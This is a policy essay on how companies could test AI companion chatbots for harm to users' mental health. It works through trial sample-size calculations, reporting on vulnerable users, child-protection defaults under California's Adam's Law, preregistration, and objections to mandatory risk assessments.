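Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance). For an average such as mood, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

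n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.05 SD, n is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300. An effect half as large requires four times as many people because d is squared.

For an event that either happens to a person or doesn't, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

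Suppose 0.10% of people have a crisis without the feature (p₁) and 0.15% have one with it (p₂). Then n is about 78,000, and in groups of that size we would expect 78 crises without the feature and 117 with it. The gap between two such counts typically varies by about 14 through chance, so a gap of 39 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In groups a tenth as large, we would expect about 8 and 12 crises, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

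| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| Crises rise from 0.10% to 0.20% | 23,500 |
| Crises rise from 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 |
| Crises rise from 0.10% to 0.11% | 1.6 million |

Suppose a company tests a companion on 500 people before release and compares them with 500 others. The test can reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 SD or more, three times the effect that leaving Facebook has on mood. It has about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Even if the companion raises the risk of a crisis by half, there is almost an even chance that nobody in the group using it has one. The company could then truthfully say that no tester came to harm, although the true crisis rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

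Small effects matter because so many people use these products. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If the share of them in crisis rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, that would be 400,000 more people. A trial with 78,000 people in each group would include about 0.02% of those users, so OpenAI could run one. A start-up with 50,000 customers could not, though several small companies could pool their results.

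Real trials often need more people than these formulas give. If only half of those offered a feature use it, the average effect is halved and the trial needs about 25,000 people in each group instead of 6,300. Measuring people's mood beforehand and adjusting for it reduces the number needed, by roughly half if earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7.

### Vulnerable users

An average can hide severe harm to a few people, so a company should report results separately for the groups it has most reason to worry about, such as people with depression. A trial designed for the average user will usually be too small for this. If 5% of participants have depression, a trial with 6,300 people in each arm includes only 315 people with depression per arm, and can reliably detect an effect on them only if it is about 0.22 standard deviations or larger. The company would have to recruit many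 more people with depression, obtain their consent and make clinical support available.

Researchers should also report results for heavy users separately, classifying them by how much they used the chatbot before the trial. A feature that keeps people talking also creates heavy users, so comparing people who were heavy users by the end would mix the feature's effect with differences in the kinds of people it attracts.

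### Protective defaults

Optional protections such as Instagram's break reminder did little in the older industries. Adam's Law requires companies to turn protections on by default for children. Under these defaults, a chatbot can't draw on past conversations (with some exceptions from age 16) or send push notifications, and a child can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

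This should work better than TikTok's prompt, which teenagers could dismiss with a passcode, but a determined teenager can still get around it. The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child who reaches it on one chatbot can open another company's. In the 2020 trial, people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. The settings also depend on age checks, which sometimes mistake minors for adults.

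### Access for outsiders

Leaks and lawsuits tend to reveal studies that found harm, and companies publish what they choose. A company could address both problems by registering each trial publicly before it starts and publishing the result whatever it is. Null results matter as much as other results because without them outsiders can't tell a harmless feature from an untested one. If Meta had registered Project Mercury, it could still have stopped the project, but the public would have known about it.

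Current rules give outsiders only limited access to evidence. Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* explains that Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms. But outside researchers have much less information than the other parties when deciding what to study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024). In California, independent auditors must check whether companies comply with Adam's Law, but the attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents will be able to read a company's child safety policy, but not the evidence that it works.

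### How chatbots differ from the older products

The warnings about social media are an imperfect guide to chatbots. Instagram mostly shows a teenager what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes something new for each user. A chatbot's behavior is therefore harder to predict, but it is easier to examine afterward because the company has a record of both sides of the conversation.

Chatbots also adapt to their users, and one that remembers six months of private conversations may affect someone quite differently than it did in the first week. A short trial could therefore miss either harm or benefit, but a long trial may outlast the version it tests. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that rate it would replace a version twice during a six-month trial. Researchers could instead withhold a feature, such as memory, from some users across several versions.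 This would measure the feature's general effect but could easily miss one bad update, for which quick scripted tests are more useful.

Chatbots may also help people more directly than a feed does. Someone thinking about suicide at 3 a.m. may have nobody else to talk to, and a good answer could lead them to call a crisis line. A trial should therefore measure benefits as carefully as harms. If a companion prevents 50 crises and causes 40, it does good on balance, but the company still has strong reason to find out whom it harmed.

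### Objections to assessment

Critics of these laws worry that companies will hire consultants to fill in forms and change nothing. Some evidence from Britain supports this worry. The chair of a House of Lords committee said in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after children's safety duties took effect. By contrast, the EU's first official report on the largest platforms concluded that they generally managed risks effectively, but it relied on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*.

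Nine months is a short time, and the British result doesn't show whether better assessments would have helped. Still, the worry that assessments become a formality seems justified when they only describe risks and policies. They would be harder to treat that way if each one had to begin with the previous forecast and what happened. A company that predicted no rise in crises and then measured one would have to explain the difference.

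Liability may also discourage companies from looking for harm, as the legal advice to Meta's researchers about their work on teenagers suggests. Under Adam's Law, companies must act on the risks they identify, and children harmed by violations can sue. This could give companies a similar reason to look less carefully, since they would then have fewer risks to act on.

Ignorance is not a complete defense, though. Jurors in Los Angeles could hold Meta responsible for dangers it should have known about. Regulators could also require a minimum set of tests, so that companies can't avoid finding harms by not looking for them. Lawmakers might bar plaintiffs from using a study as evidence if the company published it promptly and acted on it. This would protect some companies that deserve to lose in court, but it might be worth it if companies published many more studies as a result.

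Delaying a release can also do harm, because if a companion relieves loneliness, lonely people go without it during testing. An earlier California bill would have barred children from chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms. GovTech's *Child-Safety Chatbot Bill Clears Senate* reported that opponents warned of unintended consequences for innovation and support devices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025. Adam's Law relies more on assessments and default settings, and OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

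The right amount of delay depends on what could go wrong and whether the company can undo it. A company could release a small change in a writing assistant for adults to 99% of users at once and withhold it from 1% for comparison, so almost nobody would have to wait. For a feature such as erotic chat, where the company's own advisers expect users to become dependent on it and the age checks are known to fail, it makes more sense to start with a small group of verified adults. Meta's trial of hidden likes shows that a large company can test a feature in stages.
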